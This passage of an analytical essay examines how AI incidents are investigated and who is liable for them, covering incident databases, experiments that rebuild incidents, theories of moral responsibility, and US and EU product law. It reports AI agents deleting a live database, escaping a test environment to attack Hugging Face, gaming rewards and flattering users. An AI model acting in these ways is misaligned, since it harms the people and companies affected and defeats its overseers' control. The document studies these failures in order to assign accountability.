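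The line between a broken system and one with the wrong goal is also less sharp than the objection implies. Raji and colleagues count algorithms that gave healthy patients priority over sick ones for hospital beds as examples of dysfunction. UnitedHealth could defend a similar fault by pointing out that its model predicted cost well. Whether such a system "works" depends on whether investigators check it against its training target or against what patients needed. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a seller may choose a specification that is too weak for the problem. In that case, the repair is the same whether investigators ask if the product works or if it has the right target.

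### Harms that never become incidents

Their 283 cases can't show how common broken systems are, because they selected cases in which the technology had failed. Hoffmann drew a random sample, but from a database that relies on press reports, which favour striking events and controversial subjects. A larger sample would have had the same bias. Hoffmann suspects that the database under-represents integration harm in particular.

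Some harms are never recorded as incidents, such as when a feed makes millions of people slightly angrier or a chatbot gradually weakens someone's friendships. Unlike a wrongful arrest, these harms have no specific date or police record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system's providers may be unable to detect such diffuse harms, so discovery depends on reports from the people affected. But those people may not know they have been harmed. Patients whom the cost label kept out of a care programme could not see that equally sick patients were getting places, and researchers needed access to nearly 50,000 patients' records to find the pattern.

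Incident counts are a weak reason to dismiss the problem of bad targets. People tend to report a system that fails outright, but the harm from a system that pursues the wrong target may be spread so thinly that it appears only in statistics, if anyone collects them. This doesn't show that the hidden harms are larger, but it means that the share of outright failures in a database is poor evidence that they are smaller.

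Official reporting may repeat the bias. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which fits poorly when the system worked as intended. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the template from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covers more at the outset, including whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much. The European form leaves definitive causes to a later report. This is sensible because a company can do little more than guess within days of an accident, provided somebody investigates in the meantime.

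### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Newer databases concentrate on AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events and labels the agent's role in each. It reports actual harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took action, but warns that this figure reflects the events it collected, including many demonstrations by researchers, and does not measure the risk of using agents.

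A catalogue of incidents repeats the cause given in each report, and that cause may be wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested reported causes by rebuilding 96 incidents on isolated computers. Nearly every rebuilt incident had a matched control that lacked only the factor blamed in the report. They then had five recent models attempt the same task in both versions.

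In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live website shared that database. In a rebuilt version of the incident, an agent that runs the ordinary tests after fixing a bug wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the rebuilt incidents, the models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the reported cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was not.

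Investigators can run the but-for test as an experiment by repeating the incident with and without the suspected cause and comparing the results. This gives much better evidence than a plausible story. It can show that the suspected cause is able to produce the harm in current models, but not that it did so in the original incident. A failure to reproduce the incident is even weaker evidence, because reports often leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful step.

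The researchers also took 208 runs that had ended in harm, returned to the first harmful step, and let the model choose again with one thing changed, much as Anthropic did when it resampled its own transcripts. In 118 of the runs, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those 118, two or more different changes each did so. These 62 resemble the case where harm requires both faults, so preventing it can't be credited to one change alone. In the other 90 runs, no single change cut the rate by half. Some of these may be the opposite case, where either fault is enough to cause harm, which changing one thing at a time can't reveal. In 42 of the 90, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when shown a warning right before it chose, which suggests that the cause is in the model itself.

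Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained only 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task. Training could still be important, because if all five models learned the same careless habit, that habit could be necessary for every accident and still explain none of the difference between models.

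Investigators have to change the training to find out what it contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to investigate serious incidents by running the models involved in similar situations, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR proposes removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

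METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI did not extend to training. Removing data is also expensive because it requires retraining the model. To test a single change to Mythos 5's training tasks, Anthropic had to repeat the second half of the model's training.

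## Who should answer for the harm

A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused an injury without being at fault. When philosophers and courts assign responsibility, they consider not only what people caused but also what they could control and foresee, and what they owed to those they put at risk.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Traditionally, people are responsible for what they can control. If an operator uses a machine as its manual describes, she is responsible for the results, because the manual told her what to expect. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

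A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither half of this rule. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. In another of his examples, an office lift that keeps adjusting to the building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Better engineering can't remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks society will not give these machines up, so it must deal with the gap in responsibility or blame people for things they couldn't control.

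Matthias's argument is strongest for a single unlucky action by a machine that is still learning. It is much weaker for the decision to sell the machine, and he concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. That concession applies to many cases. People at OpenAI didn't choose the model's individual flattering answers, but they did release it after their own testers had expressed doubts. The developer of the health-care algorithm could have compared its scores with patients' illnesses before selling it.

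Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there is a gap. They argue that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. The answer depends on whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. On this view, the executive's half-hour may just be bad luck, provided that the lift is good enough overall. Matthias already accepts that older technology can cause blameless harm. If a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

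Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If every option is terrible, as when two patients need the last ventilator, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor a burden that nobody deserves. But in the failures from 2018 to 2026, somebody usually had a better option.

### Too many people with some control

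The more common difficulty in these failures is that many people each had some control. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of *many hands*. The person closest to an accident often didn't make the decisions behind it, which may be spread over several teams and companies. Unlike in Matthias's gap, where nobody had enough control to be at fault, people may well be at fault here, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

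Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that machine learning makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a harm. One group defines the problem and collects the data, another chooses the training method, a third picks the version with the best score, and a fourth monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which was also built by many people. A bias can enter early and grow at each later stage. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing that bias as a solvable technical problem.

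Nissenbaum also warned about two excuses. The first is that bugs are a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical system makes mistakes. If a skin-cancer detector was 94% accurate in testing, its maker can fairly say that six wrong results in every hundred were expected. But that doesn't explain a fall to 85% in a real clinic, or show that 94% was good enough to sell. The second excuse is to blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a part in the death but has no intentions.

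Victims of harm by an AI agent may not know which company to ask. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems in July 2026, but nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI. For agents that run on a vendor's model, *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes that an authorised investigator plant distinctive text where the agent will read it. The vendor would then search its logs for that text to find the account behind the agent.

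Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that all these contributors can be responsible at once, so AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Kiener distinguishes blame from answerability, the duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. Anyone who helped cause a harm they were obliged to guard against is answerable for it, even if they took every reasonable care. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

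Suppose an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up whenever the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car speeds up in one of these gaps and skids. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. On Kiener's account, Carol and Dan each owe the victims an answer, and Carol can't reduce her responsibility by blaming Dan, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it.

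Kiener admits that having so many contributors is a practical problem, since nobody can question hundreds of them and picking out a few would be arbitrary. The account also does less for victims than it first seems to. An explanation matters to a bereaved family, but it doesn't pay for anyone's care, and a specific person or organization has to provide that money.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

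One option is to name the responsible person before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose this in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued against using fully autonomous weapons. Sparrow reasoned that if such a weapon massacred surrendering soldiers, punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer, and punishing a commander who didn't control it would be unfair.

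Champagne and Tonkens argue that blaming the commander can be fair if the commander agrees to it in advance. A sufficiently senior person would sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of holding high office. A ship's captain already accepts something similar for the crew. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons themselves, and they hold that nobody should deploy them if nobody is willing to sign.

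The proposal would work well for decisions like OpenAI's in July 2026 to resume its cybersecurity tests. An executive who had to sign for the agents' behaviour would have had a strong reason to ask what anyone had seen in May. But the person who signs must have the power to refuse. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Uber's test car, had also accepted a duty in advance, and she had no say over the car's software or the decision to remove her colleague. Asking junior staff to sign would put them in a similar position, creating a moral crumple zone by contract.

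### Hilbert's chain of human decisions

Hilbert argues that courts don't need a new theory of machine responsibility, because human decisions shape a learning system at every stage. Training can't begin until somebody chooses an objective, such as a loss to reduce or a reward to increase. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher decides what the system should optimise. Four more layers of decisions follow, and the table applies all five to the hypothetical customer-retention agent that harasses people.

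| Layer | What people decide | The retention agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise | Reward it for each customer still paying after thirty days |
| 1. Training | Which data, design and feedback to use | Train it without any examples of complaints |
| 2. Deployment | Its instructions, audience and safeguards | Send its messages to customers unread |
| 3. Use | What to ask of it | Tell it to reduce cancellations this month |
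| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Leave it running after customers complain |

At each layer, a court would ask whether this person made the decision, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility to assign to it. The more specifically someone intended the result, the more responsible they are. Hilbert borrows this scale from criminal law, which ranks culpability from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

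Hilbert explains the scale with dice. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows the result of every roll and so intends it, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for one particular number, but the chance for any number is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08%. If 100,000 customers each roll five times, about 77 of them will get such a run. The maker can therefore foresee the damage without knowing which customers' rolls will cause it, and might shift responsibility to users with a clear warning.

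A language model is like a die with a huge number of sides, which its developer has loaded through training. The developer chose the process that makes some words more likely than others, even though it didn't choose the words that any one user reads. Randomness therefore doesn't excuse the developer, which should be judged on the odds it set and on what it knew or should have known about the worst outcomes, rather than on the particular answer.

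Hilbert has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and the argument helps people who sue technology companies. That is a reason to test it, and two parts of it need testing.

### Whether choosing a target means intending the result

Hilbert traces reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation to human intentions, and cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people intend the means they take to their ends. This argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack. The agents broke into another company as a means of passing a test. OpenAI's end was to measure what its models could do, and the attack didn't help with that.

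Another of Anscombe's ideas, which Hilbert also uses, works better. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who doesn't know that a plank is Smith's can intentionally saw the plank without intentionally sawing Smith's plank. The engineer who wrote the thirty-day rule intentionally rewarded keeping customers. The rule also rewarded shaming them, but the engineer didn't intend that.

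Nobody intends a system's unforeseen behaviour, even if a human chose its target. Hilbert's conclusion can still hold, because negligence by definition concerns harm that nobody intended. But responsibility then depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and the claim that it follows intention is too strong.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Hardly anyone could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked. But it was easy to predict that agents might get out of their test environment, since a team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in May. It is always predictable that AI might do some harm, so a description that broad would make every developer liable for any harm its systems cause. Hilbert wants courts to use the "appropriate level of generality" but gives no rule for finding it. A sensible rule would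 be to choose the level at which a reasonable person would know what precaution to take. Under that rule, courts would ask whether a developer could foresee agents getting out, which calls for better isolation and monitoring, rather than whether it could foresee AI doing harm, which is too general to suggest a particular precaution.

The objective also explains less in some cases than its place at the start of the chain suggests. The agent that followed the wrong partner round the coloured spheres had a correct reward, so its designers' mistake was in the training conditions. In Tempe, the main faults were in rules that engineers wrote by hand and in how Uber supervised its operators. Hilbert's other layers can cover both cases, but an investigator who looked only at the objective would miss the causes.

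### When everyone shares the duty

Hilbert writes that it "takes a village to raise an AI" and that everyone involved has a duty of care. As Kiener points out, sharing moral responsibility needn't reduce anyone's part in it. Compensation does have to be divided, as when ten companies together owe a victim $100,000.

Suppose ten companies contributed equally to a $100,000 harm, and any one of them could have prevented it by spending $20,000. The precaution was worth taking. But a company that expects to pay a tenth of the damages saves only $10,000 by taking it, so on cost alone none of the ten will spend the $20,000.

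The legal rule of *joint and several liability* is a partial answer, letting the victim collect the full sum from any one of the wrongdoers. Hilbert would use it where nobody can separate their contributions. The victim then has to win against only one company, but the rule doesn't fix the incentive, because the company that pays can usually recover the other nine shares.

Hilbert also suggests borrowing from American law on contaminated land, where a polluter that wants to pay only its share has to prove how large that share is. Another model is the US vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. According to Hilbert, roughly six in ten of its awards are settlements, paid to the injured person without an official decision on whether the vaccine caused the injury. A fund like this pays people quickly, but if every company pays the same levy, a careless company pays no more than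 a careful one.

Nuclear law in many countries instead makes the plant's operator alone liable to victims, even when a supplier provided the faulty part. The operator can then demand safety from its suppliers by contract. An equivalent rule for AI would place the main liability on whichever company could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Some contributors' faults would go unpunished, but in the example above, a company that knew it would pay the whole $100,000 would spend the $20,000 to prevent the harm.

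### Harm from competition

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that people usually divide the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a system failed or a person abused it. The essay adds a *structural* view, which looks at how competition and incentives made that step likely. On this view, harm can occur even if everyone involved acted about as reasonably as their situation allowed.

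Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to test a product thoroughly or rush it out. The table shows the first company's profit in millions of dollars, and the second company's profits follow the same pattern.

| First company | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10 | 4 |
| Rushes | 12 | 6 |

Rushing earns a company $2 million more than testing, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore rush and earn $6 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had tested. Replacing one chief executive with someone more careful might only cause that company to lose the market to its rival.

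Blaming an individual does little to stop companies from rushing, but changing the pay-offs can help a lot. If a company that rushes can expect to pay an extra $3 million in damages, it earns $9 million when its rival tests and $3 million when its rival rushes. Testing would earn it $10 million and $4 million, so testing is now better in both cases. Liability can therefore be a structural remedy, provided that it applies to all the competitors. So can a common release standard, or a deal like Meta's settlement with the states, parts of which depend on rival platforms joining.

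The structural view can also become an excuse. Nearly every company has competitors, but few have to ignore their own researchers' findings to survive. Competition explains why Facebook was slow to give up engagement in 2020, but its executives knew about the harm and had a choice. The structural view is most useful for deciding what to change, but we should still ask what particular people did.

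### Why "it worked as designed" can fail in court

One of the two kinds of physical fault in American product law is a *manufacturing defect*, which means that a product departs from its own design, like a bottle with a crack in the glass. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care, but it has a complete defense to such a claim if the product worked as designed.

In a *design defect* claim, the plaintiff accepts that the product matches its design but argues that the design is too dangerous. Saying that the product worked as intended is no defence, because the company is then conceding that every copy has the dangerous feature. If the complaint is about the choice to predict cost, a company doesn't answer it by saying that its software predicted cost exactly as intended, which would only answer a complaint about workmanship.

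Learned behaviour is hard to classify as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. OpenAI's written principles discouraged flattery, so a plaintiff might argue that GPT-4o's flattery departed from the intended design and was therefore a manufacturing defect. That would be a powerful argument, because the company's care would then be irrelevant. But courts usually look for a manufacturing defect by comparing one unit with the others, and every user got the same model, so the flattery is more naturally described as a design defect.

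To prove a design defect, a plaintiff in many states must show a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost, and without which the product isn't reasonably safe. The health-care study provided nearly ideal evidence of one, because changing only the label removed most of the measured bias. Patients might still have struggled to bring a product claim, which normally requires an injury or damaged property. The evidence is seldom so good. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's later software stopped the car in time, but American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, because that would discourage companies from making repairs.

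Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either test, and once a plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

*Negligence* concerns the company's conduct instead of its product. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for reasonable care, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

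B < P × L.

Suppose a $200,000 test would remove a 1% chance of a $50 million harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so it is negligent to skip the test. If the test cost $800,000, skipping it would not be negligent.

Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the $50 million harm in both cases, however careful it was. This gives it a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have thought of, and to consider whether to run the service at all. But it may also abandon a useful product whose benefits go mostly to other people. Design-defect law, which courts often describe as strict liability, is close to negligence because it asks whether an alternative design was reasonable. Design-defect and negligence claims often rest on the same evidence. The jury in the K.G.M. case against Meta and YouTube based its verdict on negligence.

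### The Character.AI and Workday rulings

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to its chatbots, which play characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", so she declined to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

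Design is harder to separate from expression in a chatbot than in a social media feed. Making a character that never admits to being software is a design choice, but users encounter that choice only through what the character says. Hilbert accepts that in such cases the speech itself is the harm, and that courts have no clear way to separate it from the product. The Florida court didn't have to find a way at trial, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026. Its ruling therefore shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that it can win.

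*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer and so could not have discriminated against him. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' *agent* because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim.

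The court decided only that the claim could go ahead, and it treated the employers as principals and Workday as their agent, so Hilbert is wrong to describe this as a case in which a company was "held liable as a principal". The ruling still helps with the problem of many hands, because it stops the seller and the employer from each blaming the other. It also fits poorly with the idea that responsibility depends on intention. Mobley's main claims concern the software's unequal effects, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude him.

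### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law under which people disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

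An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

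This is close to a direct reply to Matthias. If the robot pet taught itself to gallop and injured a child, its maker could not escape liability by saying it never programmed the gallop. The maker also couldn't use the usual defence that the defect appeared only after the sale if the defect came from software or updates the maker controlled, or from the lack of a needed safety update.

One defence leaves part of Matthias's gap open. A company can escape liability by showing that the defect could not have been discovered with the best scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence. Where it remains, a developer could argue that nobody knew how to detect a hidden tendency in its model. That argument should become harder to make each time researchers publish a method for finding such tendencies.

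The directive also eases the burden of proof, which Hilbert identifies as a serious obstacle for people harmed by opaque systems. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes that this is true, and the company can try to disprove it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

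Only individuals can claim under these rules, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, or the loss of data they didn't use for work. The directive therefore would not help a business in Hugging Face's position. The executive stranded by the lift would get nothing for the missed deal, because purely financial loss doesn't count. Discrimination alone doesn't count either, which excludes most complaints like Mobley's.

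A second law would have helped with some of these. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

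Opponents' objection that the proposal added little to the new product rules is fair for physical injuries but not for discrimination. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. But the employer and its supplier usually hold those facts, such as how the software scored the other applicants.
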